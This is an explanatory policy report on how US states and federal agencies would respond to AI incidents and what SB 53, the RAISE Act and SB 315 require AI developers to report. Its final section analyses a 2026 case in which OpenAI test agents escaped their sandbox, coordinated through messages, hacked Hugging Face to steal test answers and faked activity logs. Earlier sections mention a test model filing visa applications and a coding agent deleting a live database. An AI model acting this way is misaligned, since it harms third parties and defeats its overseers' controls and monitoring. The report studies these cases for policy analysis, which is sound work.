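# State Emergency Agencies and Federal Coordination in AI Incidents

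## Who runs an emergency in the United States, and who leads when AI is involved?

In the United States, local and state governments run most emergency responses, and federal agencies support them. This is true of floods, wildfires, chemical leaks and many cyber attacks on public services. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes, contributes to or comes close to causing serious harm, whether through malfunction, misuse or acting outside its developer's control. There is no separate national arrangement for responding to AI incidents yet, so governments would have to use their ordinary emergency arrangements. These don't fit AI incidents well, because the developer may be in California and the people harmed in Ohio, and most of the engineers who understand the system work for the developer rather than a government.

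### How a response builds

Suppose the control software at a town's water plant starts adding far too much chlorine. Plant operators, firefighters and paramedics get there first, usually after a 911 call. One of them, often a fire chief, becomes the incident commander and directs everybody on the scene, whatever their department. This method, the Incident Command System, was developed after California's 1970 wildfires and is now standard across the country. If the town runs short of ambulances or bottled water, it turns to the county, whose emergency managers open an operations centre, warn residents and look for supplies. If the county runs short, it turns to the state emergency agency, which plans for disasters, coordinates the response and asks for federal help.

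Neighbouring governments help each other in emergencies, which emergency managers call mutual aid. Cities and counties send each other crews under standing agreements (California's dates from 1950). The main agreement between states is the Emergency Management Assistance Compact, which Congress approved in 1996 and every state has joined. It settles in advance questions that could otherwise delay help. The state that asks for help pays for it, accepts the visitors' professional licences and carries the legal liability for their work. The compact suits emergencies in which one state needs resources that another can spare, such as fire engines. It is less clear what a state would borrow in an AI incident. It might borrow National Guard cyber teams, but few states are likely to employ anybody who could examine an advanced AI model, so other states might have little help to send.

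Federal help usually comes last, at a governor's request. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) brings money, supplies and staff under the Stafford Act, the law on presidential disaster declarations. Normally, the fire chief still commands the scene and the state still sets its own priorities. But federal agencies with their own legal powers do not need an invitation, so FBI agents could open an investigation at the water plant on the first morning.

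In the state's operations centre, officials from transport, public health, the state police, the National Guard and often the utilities work together in one room or over one network. They use the counties' reports to piece together what is happening, and decide which county gets a generator when two want the same one. They assign field work, such as fighting a fire or repairing a pump, to agencies able to do it. They also prepare the governor's declaration and the request for federal help. In California, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) does this work. It also staffs a warning centre around the clock and, since January 2026, has received the incident reports that AI developers must submit under a state law, SB 53.

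States hold these powers under the police power, a government's general authority to protect the health, safety and welfare of the people in its territory. The states had this authority before the Constitution, and the Tenth Amendment left it with them. In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905) the Supreme Court relied on it to uphold compulsory smallpox vaccination, and governors rely on it when they order evacuations or close roads. Congress has no such general authority and must rely on a specific power, such as the power over interstate commerce or national defence. With AI it could rely on either with some confidence, since companies sell their models across state lines and the armed forces use them. Both levels of government therefore have a good legal basis for acting in an AI incident, and neither basis obviously excludes the other.

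### The federal leads for a cyber incident

Now suppose the chlorine rose because an intruder had got into the plant's software. Federal agencies have had a division of labour for that case since July 2016, when President Obama signed a directive known as PPD-41, the White House's *United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016). Obama split the work by function and gave each function a lead agency:

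- The Justice Department, acting through the FBI, leads on the threat. Its agents work out who the intruder is, collect evidence and try to stop further attacks.
- The Department of Homeland Security leads on protecting systems, or "asset response". Its staff help the victim close the hole and warn others who run the same software. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress created inside the department in 2018, now does this job.
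- The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads on intelligence support, which means assembling what the spy agencies know.

Arson is handled similarly, with detectives looking for the culprit while the fire crew protects the house next door. The lead agencies form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group for a "significant" incident, roughly one likely to do demonstrable harm to national security, the economy or public safety. They did so in December 2020, after Russian intelligence broke into federal networks through software made by SolarWinds. State governments and companies can join the group when an incident affects them.

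None of this gives a federal official authority over a governor. PPD-41 organises federal agencies and leaves everyone else's duties unchanged. The law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *Presidential Policy Directive Lays Groundwork for National Incident Response Plan* (2016) that the directive did not expand existing legal requirements. The National Cyber Incident Response Plan, also from 2016, adds detail, and CISA describes it as covering the roles of state and local governments and private companies.

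PPD-41 and the 2016 National Cyber Incident Response Plan both appear to remain in force in December 2026, though both are overdue for revision. CISA released a draft *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024) for comment, marked "pre-decisional", but no final version seems to have followed. The White House has also had PPD-41 under review. Before the administration's cyber strategy came out, DiMolfetta's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* reported, citing four people familiar with the matter, that officials would re-examine the directive, including its lead agencies. President Trump published the strategy on March 6, 2026, together with an order on cybercrime. According to *President Trump's Cyber Strategy and Executive Order Combating Cybercrime* (Archie, Boynton and colleagues, 2026), the order told an interagency group to improve existing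 policy frameworks, which falls well short of replacing PPD-41. No public replacement has appeared since, although presidents do not always publish such changes.

CISA's capacity is a more immediate worry than its legal position. *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), an analysis from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute critical of the administration, reports that the agency's staff had been cut by a third and nearly all its senior career officials forced out. As of June 2026, CISA had not had a Senate-confirmed leader since Trump took office. It is the right agency for a state to call under the 2016 plan, but it may not have enough people to send.

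PPD-41 also applies only to events that endanger computers, networks or the information on them. An intrusion by an AI system clearly qualifies, and a model that breaks out of its developer's test environment into other people's systems probably does too. A wave of fake videos or a chatbot that helps somebody make a pathogen would not qualify unless a break-in was also involved.

### The federal bodies with a claim to lead on AI

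The Commerce Department has the longest-standing claim to lead when AI is involved. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests models by agreement with their developers and is the industry's main point of contact in government. The center cannot give companies orders, but the department's Bureau of Industry and Security can. On June 12, 2026, the bureau used export control powers to direct Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to the Brennan Center, the apparent reason was a tip from another company that foreign adversaries could get around the models' restrictions on finding software flaws.

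Ten days earlier, Trump had given the testing of such models mainly to other agencies. Under Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA jointly design a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and Trump specified that it does not authorize a licensing requirement. Commerce has only a consulting role, through its standards institute.

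Under the order, Treasury must also form a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. The Brennan Center reads the choice of Treasury as an attempt to fill the gap left by CISA's decline, but doubts that a department whose experience is in banking security has the expertise to lead across the government. State and local authorities appear in the order only once, among the bodies that should get easier access to cybersecurity tools. Trump also told the Attorney General to prioritize enforcing criminal law against people who use AI to break into or damage computers, but he named nobody in the order to coordinate the response to an AI incident.

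Homeland Security's claim to lead rests on CISA and on a 2003 directive in which President George W. Bush made the secretary of homeland security the principal federal official for managing domestic incidents of every kind. The trade publication ExecutiveGov reports that the department also plans an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which would presumably pass warnings between government and industry.

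The newest body with a claim to lead is the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump announced on October 4, 2026. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Its job is to coordinate the federal effort on AI, and it reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff, according to the Associated Press article *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Trump said the task force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, but he did not list governors or state emergency agencies. He also did not specify the task force's powers, according to The News International's *Trump's Super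 Intelligence Force* (2026).

Its leaders have since taken on work that looks more like incident response. On October 15 they adopted a charter that gave them 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that they also commissioned a study of AI risk from the president's science advisers. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael is to build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards). The leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but they discussed no new laws or rules at their first meeting. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies agreed in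 December to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the year, a pledge that is also voluntary.

No public document names one agency to lead the response to an AI incident. PPD-41 assigns leads by function, and only for cyber incidents. Executive Order 14409 makes three agencies jointly responsible for testing. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration also split the preparatory work. It asked Commerce's standards institute to include AI in the standards that response teams use, and planned to revise CISA's playbooks separately. In November 2026 the Justice Department created its own AI task force to keep the technology from being "manipulated by bad actors", as Bonk reported in *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

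Clayton comes closest to being a single lead, though more by accumulating posts than by design. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was to share the task force's work on the companies' pledges, but he left in November after clashing with other officials over AI security, according to *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government* (Geller, 2026). Days later, Clayton also became acting national cyber director while the White House sought Senate confirmation for a permanent one, according to *US intelligence chief gets additional role as acting national cyber director* (Geller, 2026). Clayton therefore heads the intelligence community, the AI task force and the White House cyber office. But the people who would come to help a victim work for the FBI and CISA, which belong to other departments.

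Practice has not settled who leads either. Commerce acted on a worry about Anthropic's models in June, before the new testing process could have started, while the task force handled the case of an Anthropic test model that misbehaved in October. Policy quarrels also lay behind the organisational ones. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) described the task force's mandate as reconciling "fiercely divided Cabinet factions". A state duty officer who received a report of an AI incident could reasonably call the FBI and CISA if it looked like an attack. For any other AI incident, it is hard to say which federal agency the officer should call.

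### Four kinds of AI incident

Much therefore depends on what sort of incident it is, and on who notices it first.

The first kind is loss of control at a developer, where an AI system acts outside the limits its developer set and the developer cannot promptly stop it. The October case was similar but milder. An Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman cited in Gold's *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (2026). The company is best placed to notice such an event. California might well be the first government to hear of it if the company files the report that state law requires, because many of the largest developers have their headquarters there. But that depends on the company recognising what has happened and deciding that it must report it. If the model reaches a government website, the agency that runs the site may find out sooner, and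 in the visa case that agency was federal.

In an AI-enabled attack, people use AI to do deliberate harm. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool in attempted intrusions at about thirty organisations. Federal agencies are likely to learn of this sort of espionage first, through intelligence or from the AI company. But when an attack shuts down a hospital or a county's payroll system, local staff notice first and call local and state officials, quite possibly before anyone knows that AI was involved.

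Deployed systems can also fail with no attacker involved. At PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, an AI coding agent deleted a live customer database and its backups in nine seconds, according to the Revolving Door Project's *The U.S. Government Isn't Prepared To Protect Us From Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Federal, state and local governments would ordinarily learn of such a failure only through the news. If a similar agent ran pumps or traffic signals and failed, local responders would be the first to see the effects, such as a burst water main or traffic lights that have gone out, and the state's utility or transport regulators would see them soon after. They might take days to trace the problem to software.

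Mass deception is the use of AI to mislead large numbers of people at once. The Revolving Door Project cites 63 scam advertisers who spent $49 million on more than 150,000 deepfake political ads, which promised older Americans fake benefits and collected their credit card numbers. Victims of such fraud tend to complain to their bank, the local police or the state attorney general's consumer office, so local and state officials would probably see it first, as separate complaints. The Federal Trade Commission and the FBI also take complaints, and because they receive reports from the whole country, they are more likely to notice that thousands of small losses belong to one campaign.

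## What must AI companies report to state governments?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires AI companies to report serious incidents to the state. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026, and the other two start on January 1, 2027. All three laws call a reportable event a "critical safety incident" and define it in the same words. The threshold is high enough that the developer of the model that deleted PocketOS's database would not have had to report the deletion under any of them, because nobody was hurt and a small firm's lost data is worth far less than $1 billion.

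### Which companies SB 53 covers

SB 53 followed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have created a state board for advanced AI and required developers to be able to shut their models down. After the veto, Newsom asked a working group of experts for advice. The group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended that companies disclose more about their risks and report incidents. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, put some of the group's ideas into SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the new bill as "very light-touch" in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

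The law applies to frontier developers, which the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) defines as anyone who has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had combined revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

California's SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, but it lets the state fine only the large ones. A start-up that trained a huge model with investors' money would therefore have to report incidents, but would face no civil penalty under the law if it didn't.

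Computing power is a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. The committee noted that as training becomes more efficient, developers may need less computing to build a model capable of catastrophic harm. Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, also objected to the revenue threshold. They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a small firm can build a powerful model, a point the governor's working group had made earlier. Lawmakers partly addressed these concerns by requiring the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but only the legislature can change them. The law encourages but does not require developers, however large, to report incidents involving models below the computing threshold.

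### What counts as a critical safety incident

Companies must report four kinds of event:

- **Stolen or altered weights.** Somebody gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces, and that anyone who holds them can use to run the model), changes them or copies them out, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- **Catastrophic harm.** A "catastrophic risk", as the law defines it, comes true.
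- **Loss of control.** The developer or user loses control of a model and a person dies or is injured.
- **Deception.** A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It doesn't count if the developer was running a test designed to provoke this behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if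 a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes harm from information that is already publicly available in much the same form, and harm from lawful activity by the federal government.

These conditions leave out some events that an emergency manager would want to know about. For example, a frontier model running the pumps at the water plant from the previous section might misread a sensor and add so much chlorine that 60 people need hospital treatment. The number of injuries is high enough, but the model made a mistake while doing its assigned job and was not attacking anybody or evading control. The developer could argue that this was neither a catastrophic risk coming true nor a loss of control, a term that SB 53 does not define. If the model had instead kept adding chlorine after the operators told it to stop, a single injury would probably be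 enough to require a report.

Another gap is that a developer would not have to tell California if a foreign intelligence service copied its model's weights and nobody had yet been hurt. According to the committee, lawmakers had narrowed some of the categories to events that "actually result in harm", one of several changes made to address opponents' concerns. Deception is now the only category that can apply before anyone is harmed, and the developer makes the first judgement about whether its model's behaviour has raised the risk enough to count.

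### What companies must send, and when

Under SB 53, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. The reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of the model. A company that learns more can amend its report. The law does not require the form to cover where people were hurt, whether the danger is over, or whom Cal OES should call, though the agency could presumably add those questions.

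If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the company has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which could be the local police or the FBI and need not be Cal OES. According to the committee's analysis, the company would still have 15 days to report to Cal OES. The state's emergency agency could therefore hear about the most urgent incidents two weeks after the police do, unless the police pass the news on.

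The 24-hour rule is also narrower than it seems, because it applies only to events that already qualify as critical safety incidents. The committee gave the example of a company that learns its model helped somebody develop a bioweapon. A strict reading of the definition might exclude this until somebody released the weapon, because no harm would have resulted yet. A sensible company would call the FBI anyway, but SB 53 might not require it to.

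Large developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, which often happens before release. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses. The committee called them particularly important because the most serious risks may appear well before a model reaches the public. They could be more useful to an emergency agency than the incident reports because they can arrive while there is still time to plan. The business groups thought quarterly summaries unnecessary and warned that Cal OES would have to protect them from criminals and foreign adversaries.

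Large developers must also publish a safety framework, which includes how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and review it at least once a year. Any frontier developer that releases a new model must publish a short report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. In that report, large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and describe how far outside evaluators took part. Companies may redact trade secrets and details whose release would endanger security.

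The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if it fails to report an incident, makes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk or breaks its own framework. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million. The business groups still considered the lower maximum excessive for what might be a paperwork error. They also asked for 60 days to correct mistakes, but the final law does not include this. Cities and counties cannot add their own stricter rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

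From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must also send the legislature and governor an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed. These reports may give Californians their first official indication of how often companies report incidents.

### Why the reports go to Cal OES

An earlier version of SB 53 would have required developers to send incident reports to the attorney general. Lawmakers replaced the attorney general with Cal OES in the amendments of September 5, 2025, less than a month before Newsom signed the bill, according to the successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). Neither the committee's analysis nor the act's opening findings explain the change.

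The committee linked the reporting system to the California Report, quoting a passage in which Bommasani and colleagues recommended requiring developers to report and letting users report voluntarily, because the combination would produce the most evidence. This explains why members of the public can file reports with Cal OES, but not why an emergency agency should receive them.

California may have chosen the Office of Emergency Services (OES) because it wanted an agency that could act on reports as well as study them. In the act's findings, lawmakers wrote that timely reports let the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively". New York's legislators later copied most of this sentence but kept only "monitor effectively", and they chose a financial regulator to receive the reports. Speed cannot have been California's whole reason, because the committee also wrote that law enforcement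 would be able to respond swiftly "in ways OES may not be". Lawmakers may also have thought that companies would be more candid with an agency that does not sue them. After the veto of SB 1047, an existing agency was also an easier choice than a new one.

Cal OES has built a secure web portal where developers and the public can report critical safety incidents and large developers can submit their summaries of internal risk, according to its page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The page belongs to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, the part of Cal OES that deals with cyber threats. The center is a natural place to report stolen model weights or an AI system that breaks into other computers, but a less obvious place to report a pathogen, which it would have to take to public health officials.

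Cal OES does not appear to have published how many people work on the reports or what they cost. It has hired at least one person from AI policy research, Michael Chen, who helped write *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, while at the University of Oxford. *Trust but Verify* lists how to triage information about AI incidents among the choices California faces in implementing the law, and states that California needs to make sure companies report enough information about serious incidents. Almost a year after the portal's legal basis took effect, these sympathetic experts did not regard the reporting system as finished.

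### What New York and Illinois require

According to the *Guide to the RAISE Act*, the 2025 version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act would also have involved the state's emergency agency, with developers reporting to the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services and the attorney general. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to revise it, and she signed the revisions on March 27, 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

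The revised act follows California's closely. It has the same computing and revenue thresholds, and Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes the two laws' scopes as identical apart from a few extra qualifiers in New York's. Legislators also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* (2026). A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million, and each later one up to $3 million. They kept the original bill's 72-hour deadline but made the Department of Financial Services the new recipient of the reports.

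Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), on July 6, 2026. According to the Springfield Business Journal, he said that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling to.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives incident reports | Cal OES | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the attorney general |
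| Ordinary deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining, or having good reason to believe, that an incident has occurred | 72 hours after having good reason to believe that an incident has occurred |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; safety frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
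| Power to make rules | Narrow: Cal OES may recognise equivalent federal rules | Broad: the office may write rules to carry out the act and consider further reporting requirements | No general power; the agency lists equivalent federal rules on its website |
| Independent audits | None | None | Every year for large developers |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws are in effect a national standard, since developers will offer their most advanced models in all three states. If so, the gaps in their definition of a critical safety incident also apply nationwide. A developer that did not have to report stolen model weights to California would not have to report them to New York or Illinois either.

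The deadlines differ, however. From January 2027, a San Francisco company with a serious incident will have three days to notify New York's financial regulator and two Illinois offices, but 15 days to notify Cal OES. The gap could be wider, because the New York and Illinois deadlines can start running when the company has good reason to believe an incident has happened, while California's starts when the company discovers one. Many companies will probably send all the reports together, in which case the other states' laws would get Cal OES its reports sooner.

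New York and Illinois will also have emergency contacts for large developers. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars a large developer from developing or operating a frontier model in the state until it has filed a statement naming three contacts. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has a similar requirement. SB 53 does not, so Cal OES must collect contact details another way if it wants them before an emergency.

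Illinois is the only state that requires audits. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor every year and publish the auditor's report, with redactions. An earlier version of Wiener's bill would have required audits in California from 2030, but lawmakers removed the requirement. The Illinois audit covers the company's published framework and risk disclosures. It doesn't directly cover the duty to report incidents, but it could still uncover a missed incident because the framework must describe how the company recognises one.

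### Is an emergency agency the right recipient?

An emergency agency is better placed than a financial regulator to respond when people are in danger. If a company reported that its model was interfering with hospital systems, Cal OES could use its round-the-clock warning centre and its ties to the counties to warn hospitals that same evening, while a financial regulator would have to contact someone else first.

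But California has given the agency little chance to use these strengths. The 15-day deadline suits an investigation better than an emergency response, and companies can send the urgent notice to another authority instead. In most of the reportable cases, people have already died or been injured, so local responders may well arrive before the company files anything. They might still learn something vital from the report, that an AI system is responsible and could do the same elsewhere, but after two weeks that warning would probably be too late to help much.

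There is a reasonable case for New York's choice of a financial regulator. The Department of Financial Services has required banks and insurers to report cyber incidents since 2017, generally within 72 hours, so its staff have experience getting details from companies and comparing reports. It can write rules under the RAISE Act, so if the definition of an incident proves too vague, the office can issue rules on how to apply it, whereas Cal OES would have to wait for the legislature. It may also consider requiring companies to send more information after an incident. Large developers will pay the office's running costs. However, the department does not run emergency responses, and its expertise is in finance, not in AI models or public safety.

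A technical regulator would be the best judge of a report that a model had deceived its developer. Such a report might raise only a difficult question about what the model could do next, with no victims to rescue or system to repair. Firefighters and bank examiners are equally unprepared to answer that question. None of the three states created a technical regulator, and the closest California came was the board proposed in SB 1047.

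An emergency agency seems a sensible place to send reports of immediate danger, provided that they arrive quickly and somebody there can understand them. Illinois has come closest to this. Its emergency agency and attorney general will receive reports at the same time, within 72 hours, and the attorney general can investigate the company. The agency will still need technical staff, but it should have a way to pay for them because, under the engrossed bill, large developers share the cost of administering the act.

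## Did California's reporting law catch the AI escapes of 2026?

California's reporting law, SB 53, did not catch the escapes. In July 2026, AI models under test at OpenAI got out of their test environment and broke into another company's systems. Cal OES concluded that the law did not require OpenAI to report this. The public found out because the victim noticed the intrusion and OpenAI then chose to disclose its part.

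### The July break-in and what followed

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack. It had switched off some of the safeguards that customers' versions have, and it ran the models in a sandbox, an isolated environment that is supposed to have no open internet access. The models worked as agents, taking long series of actions without a person directing each one. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that agents were leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet without permission. The managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant this behavior was. Staff repaired the affected system, and the tests resumed.

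Between July 10 and July 13, the agents broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. They were trying to steal the answers to their test. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents had found the place where agents exchanged messages, and that 700 joined the attack. The agents obtained some private data and login credentials, but there are no reports that anyone was physically hurt.

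Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI's own security alert came on July 19, eight days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI staff connected the two events the next day, and on July 21 the company announced its role, calling the event "an unprecedented cyber incident" (OpenAI, 2026).

Other developers then checked their own tests. Kyla Guru, who manages cyber threat policy at Anthropic, told California legislators on August 10 that the company had searched about 141,000 test logs and found three cases in which its models had got into real organisations' systems. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), she said these models had not escaped from a sandbox. An outside company that ran the tests had left an internet connection open, although the models'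 instructions said they had none. Meta also disclosed unauthorised access by its models, and Reuters later linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May. According to Mission Local, SB 53 covered none of these incidents.

### How the case fits the law's four categories

Jonathan Snow, deputy director of Cal OES's Homeland Security Division, told legislators at the August hearing that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that lawmakers had not meant SB 53 to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

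For three of the law's four categories, Snow was clearly right. The enacted text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers loss of control only when it is "causing death or bodily injury". In the July case, the agents went where OpenAI had tried to stop them from going and stayed there for days. That was a loss of control in the ordinary sense, but nobody was injured. The category for stolen or altered weights also requires a death or injury, and the agents were trying to get test answers, not weights.

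The agents' behaviour fits the catastrophic harm category because they carried out a cyberattack without human oversight, but the damage was too small. SB 53 counts intangible property, which presumably includes data, but a limited amount of private data from one company would fall far short of the law's $1 billion threshold.

The remaining category, deception, does not require that anyone was harmed. Soon after the disclosure, Arnold and Llerena (2026) considered it in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, written for the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank. They wrote that whether the state laws required a report "seems far from clear". The company has to report only if three conditions are all met.

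The model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing or had just used every means available to solve the task. The evidence of deception has since become stronger. Mission Local reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with the research group Redwood Research and found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs.

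The deception must also have happened outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats this as excluding the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, because OpenAI had designed the test to draw out hacking skills on a set task in a closed environment and, as far as they knew, had not planned for an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the words better, because "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer, which the test was not meant to provoke.

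Finally, the deception must show a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena thought this was the hardest condition to meet, because most improvements in AI models increase the risk to some extent and the July incident did little financial damage. But OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that capable agents could now take dangerous actions that no human had directed. That would make it awkward for OpenAI to argue that its models had not revealed a higher risk.

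Snow's answer may still be correct, but it is less certain than it sounded. He gave it 16 days before OpenAI, METR and Redwood published their full findings, and Cal OES does not appear to have changed its position since. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so a similar escape in 2027 would raise the same doubts there.

### What a report could have changed

A report under SB 53 would have done little to help Hugging Face. If OpenAI discovered the incident on July 20, when it made the connection, it would have had until August 4 to tell Cal OES. By then Hugging Face had contained the attack and the incident was public.

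The more useful warning came in late May, about six weeks before the break-in, when OpenAI's own staff saw agents getting onto the internet. A report then might have led somebody outside the company to ask whether it was safe to continue the tests. But the staff who saw the problem would have had to tell the people responsible for reporting, and OpenAI's account suggests that this information was not shared well inside the company. Changing the law would not fix that by itself, although a legal duty might give companies a reason to collect such observations in one place.

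Other developers might have benefited most. Guru said Anthropic was able to look for the problem in its own logs because OpenAI had published what happened. Anthropic found three more break-ins this way and could then notify the affected organisations. A confidential report to Cal OES might not have had this effect. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law and lets the agency pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. Rival developers are not on that list, though Cal OES could presumably issue a general warning without handing over the report.

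The report might also have contained too little detail to learn from. Arnold and Llerena listed questions that officials would need to answer, such as how difficult the sandbox was to escape, how long OpenAI took to detect the breach, whether there had been earlier signs and whether any harm was continuing. SB 53's form need not include any of these questions. Cal OES must review the reports it receives, but the law gives it no power to demand a company's records.

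Outside experts have had to rely on OpenAI's cooperation instead. Three days after the disclosure, Helen Toner, who runs a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, called on the company to share far more detail so that others could learn from the incident (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). The METR and Redwood investigation supplied some, but Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited it to the period from June 26 to July 13, which leaves out the signs in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the incident.

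Officials also cannot tell how many other incidents they have missed. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was unclear whether anybody was complying with SB 53, and that the law left "gaping holes" in what the state could find out about a serious cyberattack. If Cal OES keeps to its reading of the law, its first annual report could leave out the best-known AI incident of 2026.

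### Proposals to widen the law

On August 3, Hugging Face's chief executive called for governments to force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. OpenAI, which had not supported SB 53 until Newsom signed it, made its own request on August 21. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, it wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

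OpenAI's definition would have covered the break-in at Hugging Face and probably Anthropic's three cases. It might not have covered the events of late May, because the agents were then defeating OpenAI's own controls rather than somebody else's.

The request also drew suspicion. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Darren Kimura, who runs a company that makes AI control systems, said the extra staff and monitoring could become a "moat" protecting OpenAI from smaller competitors. OpenAI had made much the same argument against state rules a year earlier. Kimura accepted that the protections might still be necessary. His objection applies more to continuous monitoring, which costs money every day, than to a short report after an incident.

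OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session, and no such amendment appears to have passed. Senator Wiener's office did not respond when Politico asked about the request. In July he had told KQED that he still thought SB 53 was strong but that more work remained. He later told Mission Local that SB 1047, his vetoed bill, would have covered the incident.

Wiener is probably right about SB 1047. It would have required developers to report within 72 hours if, for example, a model acted autonomously in ways no user had requested or a developer's controls failed critically, even if nobody was hurt. But the event would have had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI could have raised some of the same doubts about risk that now surround SB 53's deception category.

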